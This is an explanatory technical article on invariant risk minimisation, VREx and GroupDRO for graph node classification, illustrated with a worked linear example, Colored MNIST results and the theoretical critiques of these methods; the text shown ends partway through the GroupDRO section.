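# Invariant risk minimisation, GroupDRO and domain-adversarial training on node classification: how they handle spurious features and how they compare

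## Spurious features, environments and node classification

Graph neural networks operate on graphs, which consist of nodes, the edges between them, and a list of numbers, called features, for each node. A standard task is node classification, in which some nodes have known labels and the network must predict the rest. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, the features summarise the words in each paper, and the label is the paper's subject area.

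A spurious feature predicts the label well in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose that most of the highly cited papers in the years a training set covers are from machine learning. A network trained on that set may treat a high citation count as a sign of machine learning, and then mislabel papers from a period in which another field draws the citations. Invariant risk minimisation, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) and domain-adversarial training are among the training methods that aim to stop networks from relying on such features. They come from work on images and other data without edges, and it is far from obvious that they work on graphs, because nodes differ from images in ways that matter to the methods.

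### Message passing on a single graph

Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subject classes, is a widely used test case. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. Training used the words and citations of every paper in the graph, including the test papers, but not the test papers' labels. This is the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the test nodes or whole test graphs are absent during training, which is closer to classifying newly published papers.

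Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) works by message passing. Each node's initial representation is its own features. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the representations of a node and its neighbours, multiplies it by a weight matrix shared by all nodes, and applies a nonlinear function. In the sum for node v, neighbour u has weight 1/√(du·dv), where du and dv are each node's number of neighbours plus one for the node itself. People often call this averaging, and it is the plain mean when all nodes have the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, neighbours with more connections count for less. After two layers, a node's representation depends on nodes up to two steps away, and a final step turns it into a probability for each class.

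*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) replaced these fixed weights with learned ones. For each edge, the graph attention network (GAT) uses a small trainable function to compute a score from the two nodes' transformed features. A softmax then turns the scores within each neighbourhood into positive weights that add up to 1, and the node's new representation is the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed features.

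Using a GAT instead of a GCN can both help and hurt with spurious features. A GCN does not learn how much weight to give each neighbour, so, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, it cannot pick out the part of a neighbourhood that determines the label. A GAT can in principle, because it learns these weights. But it computes them from the node features, so a spurious feature can also influence which neighbours count.

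Ignoring the edges would avoid the difficulty, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of computer-science papers with 40 subject areas and 128 features per paper, *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) reports a test accuracy of 55.5% for a neural network that ignores citations and 71.7% for a GCN.

### Why nodes are not independent samples

Standard learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. This is roughly true of a shuffled set of photographs but not of the nodes in a graph. In a citation network, a two-layer GCN classifies a paper from its ego-graph, which contains the paper and everything within two citations of it. If two papers share a reference, their ego-graphs overlap, and anything unusual about that reference affects both predictions.

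Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, treat each node's ego-graph as an input and the node's label as the output. They assume that the rest of the graph adds no information about that label. A single graph then gives one input-label pair per node, and the loss can be averaged over these pairs much as it is over images. Because the ego-graphs overlap, however, the pairs hold less information than the same number of independent ones.

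*Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) derives a bound on the test error for nodes sampled along a Markov chain, a random process in which each draw depends on the one before. The bound is looser when the influence of the starting point dies out more slowly, and the paper argues that message passing itself produces this kind of dependence. A loose bound does not prove a large error, so the measurements in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) are stronger evidence. With equal numbers of training nodes, the gap between training and test performance was 0.62 and 1.55 in two runs that drew the nodes from a few graphs, but only 0.10 and 0.06 when the nodes came from many graphs. Node classification usually has one graph to learn from, so it is closer to the few-graph runs, where the gap was larger, even before any shift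 between training and test data.

### Spurious features, environments and kinds of shift

The subject's vocabulary comes largely from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Its example is a network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network can succeed in training by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

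To deal with spurious features, Arjovsky and colleagues keep training examples separated by source, place or time. They call each part, drawn from a single distribution, an environment (other authors write "domain"). Most practitioners shuffle all examples together, which destroys any trace of where each one came from. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, keeping the two countries' examples separate preserves evidence that the link between grass and cows varies.

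An input feature is spurious if its link to the label changes from one environment to another, and invariant if the link stays the same in every environment. Wu and colleagues give an example from citation networks. They treat a paper's venue as invariant because it indicates the paper's sub-area in the same way in every environment. They treat the paper's citation index as spurious because it depends on both the sub-area and the environment, such as the year of data collection. This division is a debatable assumption, since conferences drift in scope over the years, and a dataset from one environment can't show whether it is correct.

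Environments are also harder to find for nodes than for photographs. A social-network dataset may cover several universities, and citations have dates, either of which could define environments, but Wu and colleagues observe that the training data are often a single graph with no record of each node's environment. Four years later, *CGRL* (2026), which proposes its own method, still lists the need for environment labels as a weakness of many existing approaches.

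According to *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning* (2026), training and test data can differ in their node features, graph structure, label distribution and the relationships among these. Feature shift is a change in the node features or their relationship to the label, rather than in the edges. Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same one.

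*GOOD*, a benchmark for graph methods (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), also distinguishes covariate shift from concept shift, and most later work has kept this distinction. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the distribution of the label given the input does not. For example, a later slice of a citation network might contain many more papers with long reference lists, yet a paper with any particular set of features would be as likely as before to belong to each subject. In concept shift, the distribution of the label given the input changes, so the same citation count might now indicate a different subject. The textbook definition of concept shift also requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same, but Gui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot build such a case. If they arrange the data so that, say, 90% of the examples with a certain irrelevant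 feature have one particular label, they also tie that feature to the invariant features behind the label, which changes the mix of inputs. Their concept shift therefore always includes some covariate shift.

Distribution shift in real data can be mild. On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN's accuracy was 71.7% with the split prescribed by *Open Graph Benchmark*, which trains on papers up to 2017 and tests on those from 2019 onwards, and 73.5% with a random split. Wu and colleagues widened the time gap by training on papers from before 2011. Under ordinary training, GraphSAGE, another message-passing network, had an accuracy of 42.1% on papers from 2014–2016 and 36.7% on those from 2018–2020. Citation habits and the popularity of subjects changed over those years as well as the words, so the drop doesn't measure how much the network relied on a spurious feature. Measuring that requires a case in which the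 role of each feature is known.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues use a small causal model whose version without a graph has two equations:

y = x1 + n1

x2 = y + n2 + e

The label y is the invariant feature x1 plus noise n1. The feature x2 is the label plus noise n2 and a disturbance e whose size depends on the environment. It is an effect of the label, as a citation count is partly an effect of a paper's subject. All the noise terms are independent with mean zero, and n1 and n2 have variance 1. The model is adapted from an example by Arjovsky and colleagues in which the environments change the noise in x1 and y but not in x2. The label is a number rather than a class, which makes exact solutions possible.

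Suppose the variance v of e is 0 in one training environment, 2 in another of the same size, and 25 at test time. The predictor is t1·x1 + t2·x2, with learned weights t1 and t2. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all training environments and minimises the average loss, here the squared error.

Substituting the two equations into the predictor and subtracting y gives the error on a single example:

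(t1 + t2 − 1)·x1 − (1 − t2)·n1 + t2·n2 + t2·e

Since the terms are independent, the mean squared error is the sum of their separate contributions:

(t1 + t2 − 1)²·E[x1²] + (1 − t2)² + t2²·(1 + v)

The weight t1 appears only in the first contribution, which is zero when t1 = 1 − t2. Since v averages 1 over the two training environments, ERM then minimises (1 − t2)² + 2·t2². The derivative, −2·(1 − t2) + 4·t2, is zero at t2 = 1/3, so the ERM solution is t = (2/3, 1/3), with a third of the weight on the spurious feature.

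The reason is that x2 is made from y, so it contains the noise n1, the part of the label that x1 cannot predict. Moving a third of the weight to x2 cuts n1's contribution to the squared error from 1 to 4/9. The noise n2 adds 1/9 and the disturbance adds v/9, so the total error falls as long as v is small.

| Predictor | Training, v = 0 | Training, v = 2 | Test, v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM solution, t = (2/3, 1/3) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 3.33 |
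| Invariant solution, t = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best weights for that environment alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The invariant solution, which ignores x2, has the same error in every environment and avoids the collapse at test time. However, its error is higher than that of the ERM solution in both training environments, so ordinary training would not lead to it. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Comparing the two predictors on held-out examples from the training environments would also favour the ERM solution.

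Whether to ignore x2 depends on how much the test environment differs from the training ones. The ERM solution has an error of (5 + v)/9, which is lower than the error of 1 from ignoring x2 as long as v is below 4, twice the largest value in training. Arjovsky and colleagues instead seek the smallest possible error in the worst environment that could occur, including those absent from training. If v can grow without limit, any weight on x2 makes that worst error infinite, so (1, 0) is the only solution.

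The bottom row of the table uses different weights in each environment. The best weight on x2 is 1/(2 + v), which gives 1/2 and 1/4 in training and 1/27 at test, and this instability makes x2 spurious. The best weight on x1 also changes, from 1/2 to 26/27, when x2 is in the model. The best weight is the same in every environment only for a predictor that uses x1 alone, where it is 1. In Gui and colleagues' terms, the example is a concept shift, because the same values of (x1, x2) have a different expected label in each environment. It also has the usual covariate shift, because x2 spreads out more widely as v grows.

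The same problem arises on graphs. Wu and colleagues study a version where a node's label depends on the average x1 in its neighbourhood, its x2 depends on the average label there, and the predictor is a one-layer GCN with mean pooling. Their Proposition 1 gives the ERM weights on x1 and x2 as (1 + s)/(2 + s) and 1/(2 + s), where s is the variance of e across environments. For s = 1 these are again 2/3 and 1/3. The less e varies across the training environments, the more weight the spurious feature gets, up to one half. Their proof treats the neighbourhood average of x2 as if it were y + n2 + e for the central node, which reduces the problem to the one above. If the proof kept the averaging, the exact weights would depend on the graph, but x2 would still carry information about n1, so using it would still reduce ERM's training error.

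Full-sized networks behave in much the same way, at least on data made for the purpose. Wu and colleagues generated new labels for Cora and for Amazon-Photo, a graph of products. They also added spurious features, which a separate, randomly initialised network produced from the labels and an environment number, then trained GCNs on these data. When they removed the spurious features at prediction time, the training accuracy of the ERM network fell much further than that of a network trained with their own method, explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation (EERM). The experiment shows that a GCN will use spurious features of this kind, but it doesn't measure how common they are in real graphs.

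### Five responses

Researchers disagree about how to handle spurious features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (VREx) add a penalty to the average loss to favour a predictor that is optimal, or at least equally accurate, in every environment. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead, because a low average can hide a high loss on one group. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) and Deep CORAL aim to learn representations that look alike in all environments, in the hope of removing whatever varied between them, including spurious features. Some researchers argue that graphs need their own methods, which generate artificial environments or infer hidden ones when the data have no environment labels. Others doubt that special methods are worthwhile, since ERM with a well-chosen architecture and carefully tuned settings may do about as well.

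## The case for one predictor that fits every environment: IRM and VREx

In the worked example, the best weights for x1 and x2 together differ between the two training environments, but the best weight for x1 alone is 1 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues used this difference to design a training method called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). They split a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction (they use "classifier" for regression too). If Φ retains a spurious feature, the best classifier on top of it should change between environments, because the feature's link to the label changes. They therefore argue that if one classifier is the best possible in every environment, Φ contains only invariant features.

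With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the expected label given the representation Φ. The condition therefore requires the expected label for each value of Φ to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. How often each value occurs can differ between environments, so a later slice of a citation network may contain many more papers of one type without violating the condition.

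A representation that discards the whole input can also meet the condition, and it is useless. IRM therefore asks for a low loss as well. With Rk for the loss in training environment k, and w∘Φ for the predictor that applies Φ and then w, the objective is:

minimise, over Φ and w, the sum over k of Rk(w∘Φ)

subject to: w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment k

This is a bi-level optimisation problem. Checking a candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment, and then again whenever Φ changes. For a neural network, every training step would include several complete training runs.

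*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the idea by connecting it to philosophical accounts of science, in which a fundamental theory is one that holds under many transformations of the phenomena. It points out that in Arjovsky and colleagues' example the invariant regression is also the causal one, since x1 generates the label.

### The IRMv1 penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with a single loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. They first turned the constraint into a penalty on how far w is from the best classifier in each environment. They measured this using the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which for a convex loss is zero only when w is the best classifier. The squared distance between the two classifiers is a more obvious measure, but it can change abruptly. Suppose that the representation is (x1, c·x2) and w is (1, 0). As c shrinks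 towards 0, the best weight on the second component grows without limit to compensate, so the squared distance does too, even though the penalty should vanish at c = 0. The gradient changes smoothly with c.

A second difficulty is that shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but drives this penalty towards zero. They therefore fixed w and trained only Φ. For linear classifiers they proved that w can be a single number, 1, which leaves Φ to produce the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

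minimise, over Φ, the sum over k of [ Rk(Φ) + λ·(dRk(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The term Rk(Φ) is the ordinary loss in environment k. The derivative measures how that loss would change if all predictions were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If it is negative, slightly larger predictions would lower the loss, and if it is positive, slightly smaller ones would. Squaring the derivative penalises both cases. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and as λ grows it approaches IRM with a linear classifier.

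People normally use this version when they report results for "IRM". *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification and states the assumption behind it, which is that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the useful ones stay fixed.

### Equal losses: VREx

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler test. Instead of asking whether the same classifier is best everywhere, they ask whether the predictor has the same loss everywhere. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) minimises:

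the average over k of Rk + λ·(the variance over k of Rk)

Their own formula sums the losses instead of averaging them, which only rescales λ. The averaged form used here comes from Wang and colleagues.

"Extrapolation" refers to the assumption that test environments vary in the same direction as the training ones, but further. This holds exactly in the worked example. The loss of any fixed predictor is a linear function of v, so its loss at v = 25 is 12.5 times its loss at v = 2 minus 11.5 times its loss at v = 0. For the ERM solution, 12.5·(7/9) − 11.5·(5/9) gives the 3.33 in the previous section's table. A small difference between the training losses therefore becomes a large one at test time. If a predictor's training losses are equal, its loss at v = 25 is the same as in training.

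Equalising losses can mean raising the loss in the environment where the predictor does better. Krueger and colleagues accept this and prove that it can help. In a linear causal model with three distinct interventions on every input, a predictor with equal losses in all the resulting environments must use the causal weights. The proof assumes that the label is equally noisy for all inputs.

That assumption is the main practical difference between the two methods. Suppose the noise n1 in the worked example had variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. The invariant solution (1, 0) would have losses of 1 and 3, so VREx would penalise it, whereas its IRMv1 gradient would still be zero in both environments. Krueger and colleagues found that their method performs poorly on simulated tasks of this type. Under pure covariate shift, there is no reason to expect IRM to help, because the full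 input already meets its condition. VREx can still have some effect there, because it gives more weight in training to the environments where the loss is high.

### Both penalties on the worked example

Take the two training environments with v = 0 and v = 2. For a predictor t1·x1 + t2·x2, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is twice the average of (prediction − y)·prediction, which works out as:

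2·[ (t1 + t2)·(t1 + t2 − 1)·E[x1²] − t2 + (2 + v)·t2² ]

At the ERM solution, (2/3, 1/3), the first term is zero, and the derivative is −2/9 for v = 0 and +2/9 for v = 2. Larger predictions would do better in the first environment and smaller ones in the second. The two derivatives cancel when the data are pooled, so ERM stays at this solution. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so they no longer cancel.

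The penalty is zero only if the derivative is zero in both environments. The two derivatives differ by 4·t2², so t2 must be 0. The remaining condition, t1² = t1, holds for t1 = 1 and also for t1 = 0, where the predictor always outputs zero. Of these two solutions, (1, 0) is preferred because its ordinary loss is lower.

VREx also reaches the invariant solution, by penalising the variance of the loss across environments. The two losses differ only in the term t2²·v, which is 0 in one environment and 2·t2² in the other. Each loss is t2² away from their mean, so the variance is t2⁴. This is 1/81 at the ERM solution and zero only if t2 = 0. Wang and colleagues prove that both methods can learn the invariant solution with a linear predictor on this example, but also that the guarantee fails once the data form a graph.

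Because t2⁴ is almost flat near zero, t2 shrinks slowly as λ grows. If t1 = 1 − t2, VREx minimises (1 − t2)² + 2·t2² + λ·t2⁴, and setting the derivative to zero gives 3·t2 + 2λ·t2³ = 1. The solution is about 0.24 at λ = 10 and still about 0.07 at λ = 1000. When λ is large, halving t2 requires λ to be about eight times larger.

IRMv1 is no better. Its average squared derivative equals the square of the average derivative plus 4·t2⁴, and adjusting t1 can remove the first term. The table shows what is left for both methods. Losses and penalties are averaged over environments, and x1 has a variance of 1.

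| Method | λ | Weight t2 on x2 | Error at v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| VREx | 10 | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| VREx | 1000 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| IRMv1 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.52 |
| IRMv1 | 1000 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Invariant solution | no limit | 0 | 1.00 |

At v = 25, the remainder left by a weight of 1000 does no harm, and it slightly helps IRMv1. It would matter in a more extreme environment, such as v = 1000, where the VREx predictor in the fourth row would have an error of about 6.

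Proposition 2 of Wu and colleagues, a claim about graphs, states that the variance of the loss across environments reaches its minimum if and only if the weights are (1, 0). The "only if" is wrong. In the example, the variance is t2⁴ whatever the value of t1, so (0, 0) and (5, 0) also have zero variance. The same is true in their graph version, because a predictor that ignores x2 is unaffected by the part of the data that varies. The mistake does not affect their method, EERM, because its objective also contains the average loss, which sets t1 to 1.

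### Colored MNIST

IRM became well known through an experiment on Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits to which Arjovsky and colleagues added a known spurious feature. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and the digits 5–9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that nobody can predict more than 75% of them from shape alone. They then coloured each grey image red or green to match its label, with errors in 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but in the test environment it is wrong 90% of the time.

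The table gives accuracies in per cent. The VREx figures come from Krueger and colleagues, who kept the original settings and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| VREx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Networks trained with either penalty performed almost as well as the network that never saw any colour. This showed that the idea could work in a neural network with only two training environments, but how the researchers chose the settings weakens the result considerably. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all environments, including the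 test environment. The ERM network got arbitrary settings. VREx used the settings chosen for IRMv1, so it also benefited from the test data.

In a real application the test environment is unknown, so settings can't be tuned on it. Krueger and colleagues also ran VREx in DomainBed, an evaluation suite by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments. On that suite's version of Colored MNIST, accuracy was 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for VREx. On three sets of ordinary photographs and drawings, the methods differed by at most 1.4 points. The calculation in the earlier section suggests that selection is so hard here because the predictor that uses the spurious feature scores better on held-out examples from the training environments.

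Krueger and colleagues then made three harder versions of Colored MNIST, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between the training environments. VREx had higher test accuracy than IRM in all three. To check that this wasn't due to an unlucky choice of settings, they tried 340 random combinations for each level of imbalance. In the strongly imbalanced cases they single out, IRM never did better than chance, while VREx did so in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials. VREx therefore has an advantage, but someone without access to the test data would still probably have picked a setting that fails.

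### How many environments are enough

Two environments sufficed in the worked example because only the disturbance e differed between them. If the variance of x1 also differs, and is 3 in the environment where v = 0 and 1 in the one where v = 2, the weights (1, 0.2) have an error of 0.80 in both environments. Their VREx penalty is zero and their loss is below the invariant solution's 1.00, so they have a lower VREx objective at any λ. IRMv1 fails as well, because its derivative is zero in both environments at about (0.84, 0.20), where the errors are 0.68 and 0.76, also below 1.00. A third environment would rule out both solutions, unless its variance of x1 and its v also add up to 3.

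Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear problems, invariance across the training environments carries over to all others if there are about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. With two inputs and rank 1, that is three environments, as in the example above. With 128 inputs, as for the papers in ogbn-arxiv, it ranges from 255 environments at rank 1 to 3 at rank 127.

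Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that nothing in the theory connects the rank to what IRM learns. They analyse classification in a model where the label determines the average of every feature. This link is fixed for the invariant features but depends on the environment for the others, which they call environmental features. If the observed data are a linear mix of both kinds of feature, the best solution to the IRM objective is the invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

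IRM can fail when it has too few training environments. Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features with equal noise. The average of the first feature is ±1 in one environment and ±3 in the other, with the sign given by the label, and the second feature has the reverse pattern. Neither feature has a stable link to the label, but their sum has an average of ±4 in both environments. A representation can therefore include the sum and still have the same best classifier in both. Including the sum also lowers the loss, so IRM learns this representation rather than the invariant one. In a new environment, both averages could change sign, and the sum would then indicate the wrong label. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor based entirely on such combinations can beat the invariant one in training. If only 20 of a paper's 128 features were environmental, IRM would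 need at least 21 environments under their theorem.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear representations is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features for inputs close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. As the number of environmental features grows, both its IRMv1 penalty and the share of training data on which it differs from the invariant predictor shrink exponentially. But in a test environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the ERM predictor on almost every input, and it is nearly always wrong if the correlations reverse. They extend these results to VREx and several related methods.

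Kamath and colleagues reply that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. When environments share most of their inputs, a predictor cannot behave differently in each one. The theorem also shows only that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists, not that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues prove that, for inputs with finitely many values and environments that depend smoothly enough on a parameter, almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant in the strict sense of IRM, although their proof for the linear version behind IRMv1 needs infinitely many environments.

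Whether IRM is likely to work therefore depends on the environments. It has a fair chance when a few overlapping environments differ in one respect, but not when the features are high-dimensional and vary in many ways at once. Word features collected over decades of papers look more like the second case.

### The gap between IRMv1 and IRM

Kamath and colleagues' main objection is that IRMv1 can fail where IRM itself would succeed. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each either +1 or −1. In their example, shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour disagrees with it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments, and in 90% of cases in the test environment. Shape now predicts the label better than colour even in training, so this problem should be easier than the original.

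They calculated the solutions for unlimited data. The losses below are half the mean squared error, and the IRMv1 row gives the solution as λ goes to infinity.

| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does, and the dependence increases with λ, because its penalty only measures whether multiplying all predictions by one number would reduce the loss. The IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to the label +1, and 0.29 when only the shape does. No single factor improves these outputs in either environment, so the penalty is zero. A classifier free to adjust the two values separately could improve them by different amounts in each environment, so IRM rules out this predictor.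 Adding training environments doesn't help as long as the colour is wrong in fewer than 28% of cases in each.

The damage was smaller in trained networks. When Kamath and colleagues built a Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRMv1 did clearly worse only in a network that processed shape and colour separately. With the original percentages, IRMv1 beat ERM comfortably over 100 runs with random settings. However, the network selected from those runs by training objective had a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

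IRM in its strict form can also fail, because the invariant predictor it picks need not have the smallest worst-case loss. Kamath and colleagues describe a problem with two features. Each feature has a stable link to the label on its own, but the two combined do not. Two invariant predictors then exist. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other has a lower loss in the training environments but a higher loss in some others. IRM picks the second because it can compare them only on the training data. The gap in loss is at most 0.03 in this example.

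### When the invariant features settle the label

In the worked example, x1 cannot fully predict the label, and the remaining noise is why a model would use the spurious feature. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined the opposite case, in which the invariant features contain all the information about the label. This case is common in classification, and they prove that invariance alone is not enough there.

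To see why, suppose the label is the sign of x1, where x1 is always at least 1 or at most −1, and x2 stays between −1 and 1 in training. The score x1 + 0.5·x2 then has the correct sign for every training example. No classifier could have a lower error rate in any training environment, so a test of invariance based on the error rate would not reject this one. At test time, however, an example with x1 = 2 and x2 = −10 has a score of −3 and is misclassified.

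Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries. The score above varies with x2 without any gain in accuracy, so the bottleneck favours dropping x2. They prove that the combination repairs key failures of this kind and keeps the advantages of invariance where the label is noisy. But they also show that linear classification requires much stronger restrictions on how the environments may differ than linear regression does, and that no method can succeed without them.

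Whether this argument applies to node classification depends on where the labels come from. If annotators assign a paper's subject from its text, the text nearly determines the label. Arjovsky and colleagues note that ERM has a good chance of succeeding on such problems, because the distribution of labels given the input tends to be stable across environments.

### Choosing the weight and training the network

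The worked example needs a large λ to remove the spurious feature, but it assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, even the invariant predictor has slightly different best weights in each environment. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the percentages in a three-environment version of their problem by at most half a point, for example from 25% and 10% to 24.5% and 10.5%. The linear form of IRM found the invariant predictor before the change, but afterwards only the predictor that always outputs zero met the constraint exactly. λ must therefore be large enough to suppress the spurious feature but small enough to tolerate sampling noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to find such a value. The problem is likely to be worse for nodes, because their ego-graphs overlap.

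A similar collapse occurs in practice. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) trained IRMv1 with a penalty method and with an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of each constraint during training. On one version of Colored MNIST, the test loss was 0.69 with the penalty method and 0.47 with the augmented Lagrangian method, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for a model that had only the invariant information. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half for every image has a loss of 0.69, and the penalty method had that loss on the training data too. Both methods optimised the same objective, so a poor score for IRM may partly reflect the optimiser.

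Recent theory suggests that both penalties can also be too weak early in training. In a two-layer linear network, the weight a feature receives is the product of two layer weights. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) expands the penalties in these layer weights and finds that the IRMv1 penalty begins at fourth order, as does the VREx penalty if the environments have equal losses when all weights are zero. The ordinary loss begins to change at second order. If the weights start small, the ordinary loss therefore dominates at first, and the network can learn a spurious feature before either penalty has much effect.

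*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits when there are few training environments. It proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the observed environments, an idea borrowed from VREx. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, over-invariance, in which penalties such as IRMv1 and VREx also remove minor features that are invariant. A higher λ would reduce reliance on spurious features but could also remove more of these invariant ones.

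Results outside synthetic data have been modest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM gained little over ERM on naturally occurring data. The study tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the benefit depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation was. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that invariant objectives can fail if the environment labels do not expose the mechanism that varies. For example, splitting a citation network by year helps only if the spurious correlation changes from year to year.

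## The case for training on the worst group: GroupDRO

ERM relies on a spurious feature when doing so lowers the average loss, even if it raises the loss on the few examples that break the usual pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, argue that training should concentrate on these examples. In the citation example, these are highly cited papers from other fields and little-cited papers from machine learning. A network has to use something other than citations to achieve a low loss on both these groups and the majority. GroupDRO therefore minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

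### The objective and the algorithm

GroupDRO needs to know the group of every training example, but not of test examples. With Rg for the average loss in group g and θ for the network's weights, the objective is:

minimise, over θ, the maximum over g of Rg(θ)

A mixture of groups can't have a higher loss than its worst member, so minimising the worst group's loss also minimises the worst loss over all possible mixtures. GroupDRO therefore guards against any change in the groups' proportions. It gives no guarantee for data outside those mixtures, whereas VREx assumes that test environments can differ more widely than the training ones do.

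Always training on the group that is currently worst can be unstable, as Sagawa and colleagues observed with an earlier algorithm. They instead give each group a weight qg, with all weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two updates:

1. Multiply each qg by exp(η·Rg), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
2. Take a gradient step on θ to reduce the weighted loss, the sum over g of qg·Rg(θ).

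In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from small batches of examples and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It provably converges when the losses are convex, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

The environments v = 0 and v = 2 of the worked example can serve as the two groups. Training starts from the ERM solution, (2/3, 1/3), with equal group weights and η = 1. The losses are 0.56 and 0.78, their exponentials are 1.74 and 2.18, and the new group weights are 0.44 and 0.56. The derivative of the loss with respect to t2 is −2/3 in the first environment and +2/3 in the second. These cancel with equal weights, but their weighted sum with the new weights is 0.07, so a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers t2 from 0.333 to 0.326.

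### What it does to the worked example

The environment with v = 2 has the higher loss for every predictor that uses x2, so its weight keeps growing and approaches 1. GroupDRO ends up with the best predictor for that environment alone, t = (3/4, 1/4).

| Predictor | Training, v = 0 | Training, v = 2 | Test, v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, t = (2/3, 1/3) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 3.33 |
| GroupDRO, t = (3/4, 1/4) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 2.19 |
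| Invariant solution, t = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GroupDRO relies less on the spurious feature than ERM but does not drop it, because x2 is still useful when v = 2. Ignoring x2 would raise the worst training loss from 0.75 to 1.00. VREx reaches the same solution at λ = 8, and a larger λ would reduce t2 further. GroupDRO has no such setting, so reducing t2 would require a more extreme training environment, and even v = 25 would leave a weight of 1/27 on x2.

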